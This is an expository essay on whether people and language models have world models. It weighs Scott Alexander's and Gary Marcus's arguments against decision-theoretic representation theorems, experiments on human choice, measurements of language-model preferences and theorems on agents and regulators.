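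People also gave unexpected answers to the other prompts. One person completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Dothraki", an invented language from *Game of Thrones*. Across three prompts of this type, a third of the answers did not give the obvious language. Another prompt has the speaker leave her keys in a pub and go home, then ends with "My keys are now". Marcus had marked GPT-3 wrong for putting the keys in her purse, but half of the people also put them somewhere other than the pub. Alexander had already defended this kind of answer, arguing that nobody had told GPT-3 to treat the prompts as logic problems and that people rarely say something is "now" somewhere unless it has moved.

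The test was small and informal, and the company used it to advertise its services. It does show that an odd completion is not necessarily a failure of common sense. But the details of the human answers weaken the comparison with GPT-3. One person who put the lawyer in swimwear hoped that the judge would not hold him in contempt. Another thought it might distract the jury from the evidence, and a third expected the lawyer to end up on a celebrity gossip site. These jokes suggest that the writers knew nobody dresses like this in court. In GPT-3's version, a bailiff escorted the lawyer to the courtroom as if nothing were unusual. A scorer who looks only at the choice of clothes will miss this difference.

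### Arguments from the brain

Alexander also argued from biology that the same kind of tissue could learn to model the world without a special design. When one part of the brain dies, he wrote, another can usually take over. People also have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for one to have evolved. He concluded that a region's function depends largely on what it is connected to, such as the eyes or the muscles, and on what it learns from those connections.

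"Usually" is too strong, since many adults never fully recover their speech after a stroke. Alexander accepted that much in the brain is hard-coded, and claimed only that the hard-coding helps but isn't completely necessary. Reading is his best example, because it shows that the brain can develop a specialised area for a skill that evolution never selected for. However, children learning to read can already see, understand speech and follow a teacher, and the example doesn't show that those abilities came from undifferentiated tissue too.

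Alexander also argued that the roughly five million years separating people from chimpanzees were long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but too short for it to produce a fundamentally new architecture. Growth alone might therefore have produced abilities that smaller brains lacked. He saw a parallel in GPT-3, whose makers reported new abilities such as unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. He put the brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible" because nobody knows how to make the comparison properly. If it is even roughly right, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, and its failures were weak evidence of what a brain-sized network could do.

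The argument about time assumes that our common ancestor with chimpanzees had no world model, or only a poor one. Tenenbaum believes that even mice can model their surroundings. If he is right, evolution enlarged a brain that already had this ability, which would tell us little about what happens when engineers enlarge a network that starts without it. Alexander, who put his odds near 50-50, conceded that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, might be "magic".

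### Marcus's replies

Marcus answered the evidence about unschooled people in a footnote. He distinguished a general intelligence that copies people exactly from one that does better than people where they are particularly flawed. He wrote that Luria's interviews were relevant only to the first, which he regarded as a straw man. Engineers who want a machine that reasons dependably gain nothing by learning that a villager in 1931 would have failed the same test. This is a good reply to anyone who excuses a language model's mistakes by pointing to human ones. But Alexander was using the villagers to question what a mistake shows about the mind that makes it, and the footnote does not answer that question.

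Marcus, who studied the subject in his doctoral research with Steven Pinker, added that particular kinds of error can reveal whether a program is a good model of human thought. This suggests that comparing errors is a better test than comparing total scores. If the five-year-old and GPT-3 had missed the same questions and given similar reasons, that would have supported Alexander's claim that they were doing the same thing at different levels of skill.

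Marcus complained that he had claimed evidence, not proof, and quoted a sentence in which Alexander attributed to him the view that GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end. Alexander's essay now says "provide evidence". The change matters because a single five-year-old who makes silly mistakes might refute a proof but can only weaken evidence. Marcus's evidence included BIG-bench, a collection of tests with 442 authors, which had just shown that some abilities improved as models grew while others did not.

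Alexander and Marcus disagreed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Alexander put the chance that the first general intelligence would need another paradigm shift at 60%, and Marcus put it at 90%. They differed more over whether the shift would involve the explicit symbols that Marcus favours, which Marcus thought 80% likely and Alexander 34%.

### Two different claims about world models

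When Alexander compared world models with utility functions, he combined two claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that "world model" only summarizes how people behave. They act roughly as if they consulted an inner model, but they use only rules of thumb. The structural claim is that a world model exists in the brain or the neural network, and that it forms through learning to predict, without anyone designing it.

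Suppose the woman with clothes at the dry cleaner's hears that her sister has collected them. If the descriptive claim is right, she has separate habits for saying where her things are, planning her errands and deciding what to wear on Friday. The habits usually agree, but each has to adjust to the news separately, so she may still walk to the shop. If the structural claim is right, all her answers depend on one representation of where the clothes are, so they all change when she updates it. Marcus believes that people have such a representation. He and a supporter of the structural claim can therefore agree about people and argue only about whether prediction can produce the same thing in a network, whereas he and a supporter of the descriptive claim disagree about people too.

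The 2022 essay supports both claims. Its "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate a mathematical ideal fit the descriptive claim, and its description of world-modelling as one of the deepest abilities a growing brain develops fits the structural one. Someone could accept parts of both by saying the structure is real but rough. Alexander uses the term even more loosely in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He retells a story about a Soviet television hoax which claimed that Lenin had been a mushroom. Some party members asked the regional committee whether it was true, and an official reportedly replied that a mammal can't be a plant. Alexander concludes that "much like LLMs, lots of people don't really have world models", and that they believe what their friends believe. Here, having a world model means understanding a subject well enough to reject nonsense about it, and people who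 lack one in this sense can presumably still find their way home.

### Prediction as the builder

Alexander argues for the structural claim in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay answering people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor". He thinks they confuse different levels of optimisation, meaning the successive processes that shaped the system.

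| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A world model and ordinary steps of thought | Probably a world model too |
| What carries it out | Neurons | Calculations in the network |

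The genome can't contain everything a person needs to know. Some of it, such as the vocabulary of her language or her mother's face, varies between cultures or people. Much of the rest, such as how to walk, could in theory be included, but the genome is too small to make that worthwhile. Instead, humans evolved brains that learn. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts its connections when the predictions are wrong. Alexander argues that this builds a world model, because the best way to predict what will happen near a tiger is to know things about tigers, including that they pounce and roughly where this one will land. Companies likewise found it inefficient to write in everything a language model should know, so they built models that learn from text.

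Each level explains how the next one came about, but not how it works. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children. She isn't predicting her next sensation either, even if she learned addition partly because it predicted what her teacher would say after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this oversimplifies how children learn. Similarly, a network that learned by predicting tokens doesn't have to work out an answer by estimating which token usually comes next. He supports this with an Anthropic study of how its model Claude determines where to break a line.

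This is a strong objection to the view that the training task alone shows what a network contains. But it doesn't show that any particular network contains a world model, and Alexander says only that what is inside "probably looks like a world-model". The comparison with people also depends on predictive coding being broadly right about the brain.

Accurate prediction also doesn't require a world model. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay that collects objections to the idea that larger language models will be enough for general intelligence, describes a hypothetical program that stores all its training text in a lookup table. For any passage in the table, the program gives the most common continuation, and for anything else it guesses. With enough text and memory, it would eventually predict as accurately as anyone wanted without having a model of anything. Nobody could build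 this program, because the number of possible passages is far too large. A supporter of Alexander can therefore reply that a real network, with limited memory and text, has to find something more compact than a table.

A more compact system could still be a set of heuristics. The same essay describes a child who gets a decent mark in arithmetic by memorising special cases. Anything times zero is zero, anything times one stays the same, and a single digit times eleven is that digit written twice. These rules are much shorter than a table of every answer, but the child still doesn't understand multiplication. The essay also reports that even GPT-1 was better than people at predicting the next word, though nobody would have trusted it to answer questions as well as a person. A system can be very good at its training task without the understanding that people use to do it.

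What a network learns also depends on what it has to predict. Someone who faces a tiger needs to predict where it will land, whereas someone telling the story usually says only that it pounced. Alexander accepts that people and language models may differ because they learned from different prediction tasks, and that some of these differences may be important. Even in chess, where the written moves determine the whole position, a network trained to predict moves doesn't always learn the general rule. Marosi and Antal's small network learned to answer a knight's check without getting any better at blocking checks from other pieces.

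## What the comparison with utility functions claims

When Alexander wrote that people have world models only in the way they have utility functions, he left open what it means to have a utility function. Decision theorists know how to calculate one from a person's choices and which conditions those choices must meet. Most accept that real people break those conditions. They disagree about what the calculation shows about the person, and the same disagreement arises over world models.

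### Measuring how much someone wants something

Suppose someone would rather go on holiday to Bangkok than to Amsterdam, and would rather go to Cardiff than to either. Any three rising numbers record this order, but they don't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which uses it to explain a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Offer her a lottery in which she wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she doesn't mind whether she gets the lottery or a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must be worth the same as the lottery:

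$$u(\text{Bangkok}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The method measures only relative distances between one person's options, so it can't show whether she wants to see Bangkok more than her neighbour does.

The distances between utilities matter when a choice involves risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone who expects rain with a probability of 0.6 has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking without it in dry weather is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the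 same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it at home.

All this assumes that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences fit this rule exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options, even if only to say that they are equally good.
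- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: when one option lies between two others, some lottery over the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if she prefers one option to another, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.

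The usual defence of transitivity is that anyone with circular preferences would pay to swap one thing for the next until she was back where she started, with less money. Continuity may hold even when one of the prizes is death. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem. It establishes that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions can be described as if she had a particular formal structure, in this case a utility function.

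### A picture of the world from bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their chances attached. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to judge the weather for herself. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to work out such judgements from preferences too. He treated an act as an assignment of an outcome to every state the world might be in. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for instance, brings a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts meet his conditions, there is a single set of probabilities, and a utility function that is fixed apart from its scale, such that she always prefers the act with the higher value of

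$$U(f) = \sum_i P(s_i)\, u(f(s_i))$$

Here $P(s_i)$ is the probability she gives to state $s_i$, and $u(f(s_i))$ is the utility of what act $f$ brings about in that state.

A person's preferences between bets can reveal her probabilities. The woman whose clothes were at the dry cleaner's isn't sure whether her sister has collected them. Suppose she can choose between a bet that wins a prize if the clothes are still at the shop and one that wins the same prize if her sister has them. If she picks the first, she thinks the clothes are more likely to be at the shop. This inference works only if she would enjoy the prize equally in either case and a bigger prize would not change her pick. Savage's conditions include both requirements. Comparing her bet with one on coin tosses can then put a number on her probability. If she is indifferent between betting on the shop and betting that two fair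 coins won't both come up heads, her probability for the shop is 3/4.

These probabilities are a picture of the world, since they cover every state that matters to her choices. One theorem yields both a utility function and something like a world model from the same preferences, and it yields neither if the preferences break its conditions. This gives Alexander's comparison a formal basis, although he didn't mention it.

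The picture is closest to a state representation with uncertainty added. A transition model would also predict the results of the woman's actions, but in Savage's theory, whoever sets up the problem specifies what each act brings about in each state. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory is closer to a transition model because the value of an act depends on how probable each result is given that she performs it. For example, she would have a probability of finding her suit if she walks to the shop. Both theories start from preferences, while a more recent theorem starts from an agent's success at reaching many different goals.

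Savage's theorem also requires far more preferences than anyone has. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman planning an outing must have preferences about an act that has her taking a bathing suit to the beach if her friends go to the tennis courts, and about another that brings everyone total bliss even if a meteor wipes out humanity. No experimenter could offer her these choices, so nobody can derive a real person's complete picture of the world from their bets.

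A world model also has to change when news arrives, and the standard ideal for this is Bayes' rule. According to the psychologist Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, most work that measures human thinking against an ideal solution uses this rule. Suppose the woman gives the shop a probability of 0.8 and her sister 0.2, and then finds that the cleaner's ticket has gone from the drawer. She thinks the ticket would be missing with a probability of 0.9 if her sister had gone to the shop, and 0.1 otherwise. Her new probability that her sister has the clothes is

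$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

Alexander didn't say which "beautiful mathematical formalism" a good world model approximates, but a set of probabilities that follows this rule is the obvious candidate.

### How people break the conditions

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version to 72 people for a paper published in 1979, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. It is easiest to picture as a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

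| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 18% |
| Lottery 2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| Lottery 3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 83% |
| Lottery 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

People chose between lotteries 1 and 2, and between lotteries 3 and 4. Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Without them, lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3, and lottery 2 to lottery 4. Yet 61% of people chose both lottery 2 and lottery 3. No utility function fits that combination, because if winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring lottery 2 requires $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, while preferring lottery 3 requires the reverse inequality.

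The people who chose this way had a reason. Giving up a certain 2,400 for a slightly larger prize and a 1% risk of nothing seems foolish, but an extra 1% risk hardly matters when they will most likely win nothing anyway. Some theorists therefore think the condition is wrong, rather than the people's choices.

Preference reversals are harder to excuse. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a safe bet over a risky one of similar average value, but put a higher price on the risky one. For example, the safe bet might have a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lose $1, while the risky bet has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

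The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. One thing they suspected was that people were careless because nothing was at stake. With imaginary money, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the risky one higher 56% of the time. With real money, the figure rose to 70%, while people who had chosen the risky bet priced the safe one higher only 13% of the time.

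Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most such reversals to people overpricing the risky bet, and only about a tenth to preferences that ran in a circle. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, may therefore be wrong to take the reversals as a sign that people habitually violate transitivity. Whichever explanation is right, people do not look up one stored value for each bet and use it to answer both questions. Marcus argued about language models that a system with a single record gives consistent answers however someone asks, and by that standard people have no record of what these bets are worth to them.

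Alexander could reply that he claimed only that people approximate the ideal. Meacham and Weisberg argue that, in the case of utility, such a claim is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. It is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better, and several do. One is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to their current position and give too much weight to small probabilities.

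Alexander wrote that our thought patterns approximate the formalism "when they perform well". This qualification partly protects his claim from prospect theory, which describes how people usually choose, not how they choose at their best. But the claim is circular unless he can recognise good performance by something other than agreement with the formalism. For world models he can, by checking whether the woman gets her clothes back. The claim can still fail, because a mind can perform well without coming close to the ideal. Davis cites cases in which a simple heuristic does better than an approximation to Bayes' rule that has the same limited time and memory.

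### What an imperfect fit could mean

On the as-if reading, a formal model describes behaviour and implies nothing about the mechanism that produces it. In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. He may know no mathematics, but the formulas still predict his shots. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* takes the same view of rational people, who need only act as if they maximised expected utility. Davis writes that psychologists have usually offered models of ideal reasoning as useful descriptions of behaviour rather than explanations of the mechanism.

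The descriptive claim in Alexander's essay applies this to world models. It is easy to satisfy, and a large enough lookup table would qualify too. Meacham and Weisberg make a similar point about utility by noting that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* defends a position between this view and a literal one. It shows a simple pattern of black and white bars several times, with different amounts of random error. When 1% of the dots are wrong, "alternating bars, with these exceptions" is a much shorter description than a list of every dot. When half are wrong, no trace of the bars remains. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description like this, and that beliefs and desires are such patterns in what people do.

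Someone who assumes that the woman knows where her clothes are can predict what she will tell her sister, which way she will walk and what she will plan to wear on Friday. Without that assumption, they would need to learn each habit separately. On Dennett's view, her world model is real because assuming it simplifies prediction in this way, and an occasional silly answer is like a wrong dot in a pattern. World models would then come in degrees, and a system could have a good model of chess openings and a poor one of courtrooms. Alexander's remark about messy thought patterns that approximate a formalism fits this reading best. This reading commits him to more than the as-if reading does, because the assumption has to keep yielding correct predictions in new situations.

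The literal reading requires some part of the mechanism to serve as the utility function or world model. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons in monkeys' brains that might encode utility. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other. Some neurons' firing tracked the value of a juice on offer, and others' tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, regardless of which side the juice was on or which way the monkey had to look. A literal world model would likewise be activity in the woman's brain that represents where her clothes are, and changes in that activity would change what she says and does.

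A mechanism of this kind can exist without fitting the formalism well. A monkey with neurons that track value might still make choices that violate expected utility theory, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still has a mechanism for measuring weight. Someone could therefore accept everything Alexander wrote about human error and still believe, with Marcus, that people have an actual model of the world in their heads, because errors are much stronger evidence that the model is inaccurate than that it doesn't exist.

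A good fit doesn't prove there is a mechanism either. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and expects one plan to endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Anyone who applied the theorem to his preferences would credit him with beliefs and desires he no longer has.

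Even a complete account of the mechanism might leave the question open. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an ones, she switches to the Xi'an noodles. On one model, she has a fixed ranking of dishes that she can consult only through noisy impressions, and the extra dish gives her a hint about it. On a rival model, there is no ranking behind the impressions, and her preferences are her tendency to form them. Aronowitz gives the two models the same mathematics, so they predict the same choices and differ only in which part of the process counts as her preferences.

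To show that the rival model makes sense, Aronowitz uses a Galton box, in which balls drop through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell-shaped curve. The box produces this curve without containing any record of it. She doubts that brain data could easily settle which model is right, because decision theory doesn't specify what a preference should look like in the brain. In her view, very consistent behaviour favours a stored ranking and very erratic behaviour favours a mere tendency, but people are somewhere in between. The same problem arises when ChatGPT calls Harry Shearer British. ChatGPT may have a correct record that it reads badly, or only a tendency to give one answer more often than another.

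### Making any behaviour fit

The Allais choices no longer violate expected utility theory if winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. The first outcome could include regret, in which case the two pairs of lotteries no longer match. This may well be the right description of what people care about, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, redescribing outcomes in this way can explain away any violation. An even cruder version assigns a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does next and 0 to everything else, which would make anything a utility maximiser, including a falling stone.

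Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. These choices can still maximise utility if we suppose that the shoppers take a special pleasure in grocery bargains. But if utility can include every habit and impulse in this way, it is only what remains of a preference after subtracting belief, and the claim that people maximise it has no content. Defenders of the theory can restrict what counts as a difference between outcomes, by asking for simple descriptions or for differences that a reasonable person would care about, but these restrictions don't come from the theorem.

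A world model inferred from behaviour has the same weakness. Suppose the woman walks to the dry cleaner's after her sister has collected the suit. She may think the suit is still there, or she may know that it isn't and want to chat with the owner. An observer who can attribute any desire to her can make almost any world model consistent with almost any walk she takes.

A world model can be checked against the facts in a way that a utility function can't. The suit is either in the shop or not, but no comparable fact settles whether someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok has made a mistake. The philosopher John Broome treats utility as a measure of what is objectively better, but nobody can check that by looking, as they can with the suit. So an observer who explains away a system's errors by attributing odd beliefs to it ends up with a visibly false world model, while attributing odd desires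 to it produces an unusual utility function that nobody can refute.

This check tests whether a picture of the world is accurate, not whether the system has one, since a lookup table can be full of correct answers and, as Marcus allows, a real world model can contain errors. The link with the world is more useful for experiments. An experimenter can move the suit, tell the woman once, and see whether all her answers and plans change together while her fondness for the suit stays the same. Such an experiment is much harder to design for utility, because news seldom determines how much she should now like Cardiff.

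### Different pictures behind the same choices

The theorems also leave room for more than one answer. Jeffrey's theory makes more realistic demands on people than Savage's, but it doesn't always fix a single set of probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks a fine weekend and a wet one equally likely, and gives the news of a fine one a value of 1 and the news of a wet one a value of −1. Beth thinks the fine weekend three times as likely, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but minds rain more, so that her values are 1 and −3. For both, the weekend as a whole has an expected value of 0. The formulas that turn Ann into Beth, with $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, are

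$$P' = P\,(1 + \lambda V), \qquad V' = V\,\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda V}$$

where $P$ is the probability of a state of affairs and $V$ its value. If the rest of Beth's probabilities and values follow the same formulas, she and Ann will have the same preferences about everything. They disagree about the weather, and nobody could discover it from their choices.

Savage's conditions rule this out only if we already assume that people have probabilities and maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit a person who does neither. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula for such a person, replacing each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$, so that 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 become 0, 2 and 8. These numbers break the laws of probability but stay in the same order, and they lead to the same choices if the rule for choosing is changed to suit them.

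Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such descriptions are real. On his view, it is a fact that the woman thinks the shop more likely than her sister's flat, but not that she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the size of such differences affects how people behave. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but most people would need a moment to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The gap in confidence helps explain the difference in thinking time, so its size is probably real, even though the final choices don't reveal it.

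The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allows for other readings but says the standard one is probably the best explanation of why someone's preferences are so orderly. That argument is reasonable for a person who meets Savage's conditions, but weaker for people who choose as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did.

World models share this defect, but there are more ways to reduce it. The philosopher James Joyce showed that Jeffrey's theory yields a single set of probabilities if one adds separate judgements about which things are more likely than others. One can ask Ann and Beth about the weather as well as watch what they do. One can also show them both a forecast and see whose plans change. None of these methods can distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same answers.

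The two things Alexander compared also differ in scope and detail. *On Goal-Models*, an online essay, describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually on a few simple features. Someone building a cathedral has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together, but may not know how to score every other cathedral. The essay suggests that human goals are more like world models than utility functions, and that a world model may consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict. A commenter adds that a function treated only as a pairing of inputs with outputs is a lookup table, whereas a program also contains the steps that produce the outputs.

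This counts against the comparison as Alexander drew it. Craik meant his small-scale model to describe the steps by which an organism works out what to do, whereas a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and was never meant to describe the steps people take in choosing. People lack utility functions in any literal sense if their choices don't fit those numbers. But to show that they lack world models in Craik's sense, one would have to show that they reach their answers in some other way.

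### Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether language models have utility functions. They described 500 outcomes in words, repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, and calculated the utilities that best fitted the answers. Each utility was a spread of values rather than a single number, which allowed for inconsistent choices between outcomes with nearly equal utilities.

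The fit improved with the models' scores on a general test of knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. The value of a lottery also came closer to the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. On open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest calculated utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also partly predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

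The main criticism is that the method creates some of the structure it finds. The models had to pick one of two options, so they always expressed a preference, whether or not they had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness is guaranteed if preferences are nothing more than choices and the person has to choose. Models also sometimes pick the first or second option regardless of what it is. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent, though it might instead have been following a rule about position without evaluating the outcomes.

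This criticism doesn't explain the trend, since small and large models faced the same forced choices and only the large ones produced a good fit. The trend is some evidence that orderly preferences can develop without anyone adding a utility function to the network, and Alexander expects world models to develop in a similar way, without being built in. But a model could also get better at reproducing the preferences that people commonly express in writing, which would make its answers more consistent. Ranking 500 described outcomes also doesn't require a record of the current state of the world, so a language model could have perfectly consistent views about bathing suits and business suits and still lose track of which suit is at the dry cleaner's.

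## Whether success at many goals guarantees a world model

Savage's theorem yields a picture of the world that fits someone's preferences, but the picture may be false. A woman who is certain that her suit is at the dry cleaner's can meet all the theorem's conditions even after her sister has collected it. Other theorems start from success, on the idea that an agent that reliably achieves its aims must have something right about how the world works.

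### The good regulator

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt at such a proof in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within certain limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex".

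The proof also uses a very weak sense of "model". According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby showed that, under several strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. They treated this set of responses as the model, even though the response could be the same for every state. For example, a heater that is always on would count as a model of any room it keeps at a steady temperature.

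Virgo and colleagues prove a different version. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within the acceptable range forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with new sensory input. But the beliefs may be trivial, since even a thermostat that does nothing is a good regulator if its room never gets cold. The beliefs also belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. This is close to the as-if reading, although Virgo and colleagues agree with Dennett that the patterns behind such an interpretation are real.

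### From one task to many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume an agent that succeeds at many goals in the same environment. They prove that the agent's choices determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. The probabilities recovered from those choices form a transition model, which is a world model in the stronger sense, and it has to be roughly accurate.

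The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can choose between at least two actions in each. Action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Its policy is a rule that gives an action based on the goal and what has happened so far.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple goals into a series or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.

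The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. It must do this well relative to the best agent at every goal up to depth $n$. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or whether its preferences are orderly.

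### Working out a probability from choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two outcomes that can't both happen. Suppose the dry cleaner has a suit ready the next morning with probability 0.7, and the woman will leave a suit there ten times. She can aim for the suit to be ready the next morning at most $k$ of those times, or more than $k$. She commits on the first day by leaving home through the front door for "at most" or the back door for "more than". Nothing she does later changes her chances, so she should commit to the more likely outcome.

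If $k$ is 6, she should use the back door, because the probability that the suit will be ready more than six times is 0.65. If $k$ is 7, she should use the front door, because the probability that it will be ready at most seven times is 0.62. Someone who sees only which door she uses can infer from the switch at 7 that the probability of the suit being ready on a given visit is about 7/10. Any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so a more precise estimate needs more than ten visits.

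An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, the woman may choose the less likely outcome as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. She could then switch at 6, 7 or 8.

Richens and colleagues can repeat this procedure for every combination of state, action and result. Each visit adds two sub-goals, one for asking for the suit and one for the result, and the choice of door adds another, so ten visits make a goal of depth 21. They prove that the estimate differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

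$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth $n$ | Visits | Error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Error if $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 guarantees nothing, because an estimate of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But an agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one must still contain fairly accurate probabilities if it is that successful on goals of depth 1001.

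The guarantee is weak for rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, an estimate of a 0.01 probability can be off by about 0.015, more than the probability itself. So the woman could be very good at her errands without knowing that the shop occasionally loses a suit.

This theorem avoids a problem with Savage's, which requires inferring beliefs and desires together. In Jeffrey's version of Savage's approach, Ann and Beth could disagree about the weather and still make all the same choices. In this theorem, the experimenter sets the goal and so has to infer only the agent's knowledge. Richens and colleagues add that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so such a fit doesn't show what the agent has learned.

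### Why one-step goals are not enough

Suppose the woman can ask for her suit by phone or in person, and cares only about what happens immediately afterwards. To do as well as possible, she needs to know which method is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent chooses perfectly for every one-step goal, its choices don't limit what any transition probability could be. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is perfect whatever the probabilities are.

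We can still learn a little from her choices. If she chooses perfectly and phones, phoning must be at least as likely to work as going in person. But the two probabilities could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%.

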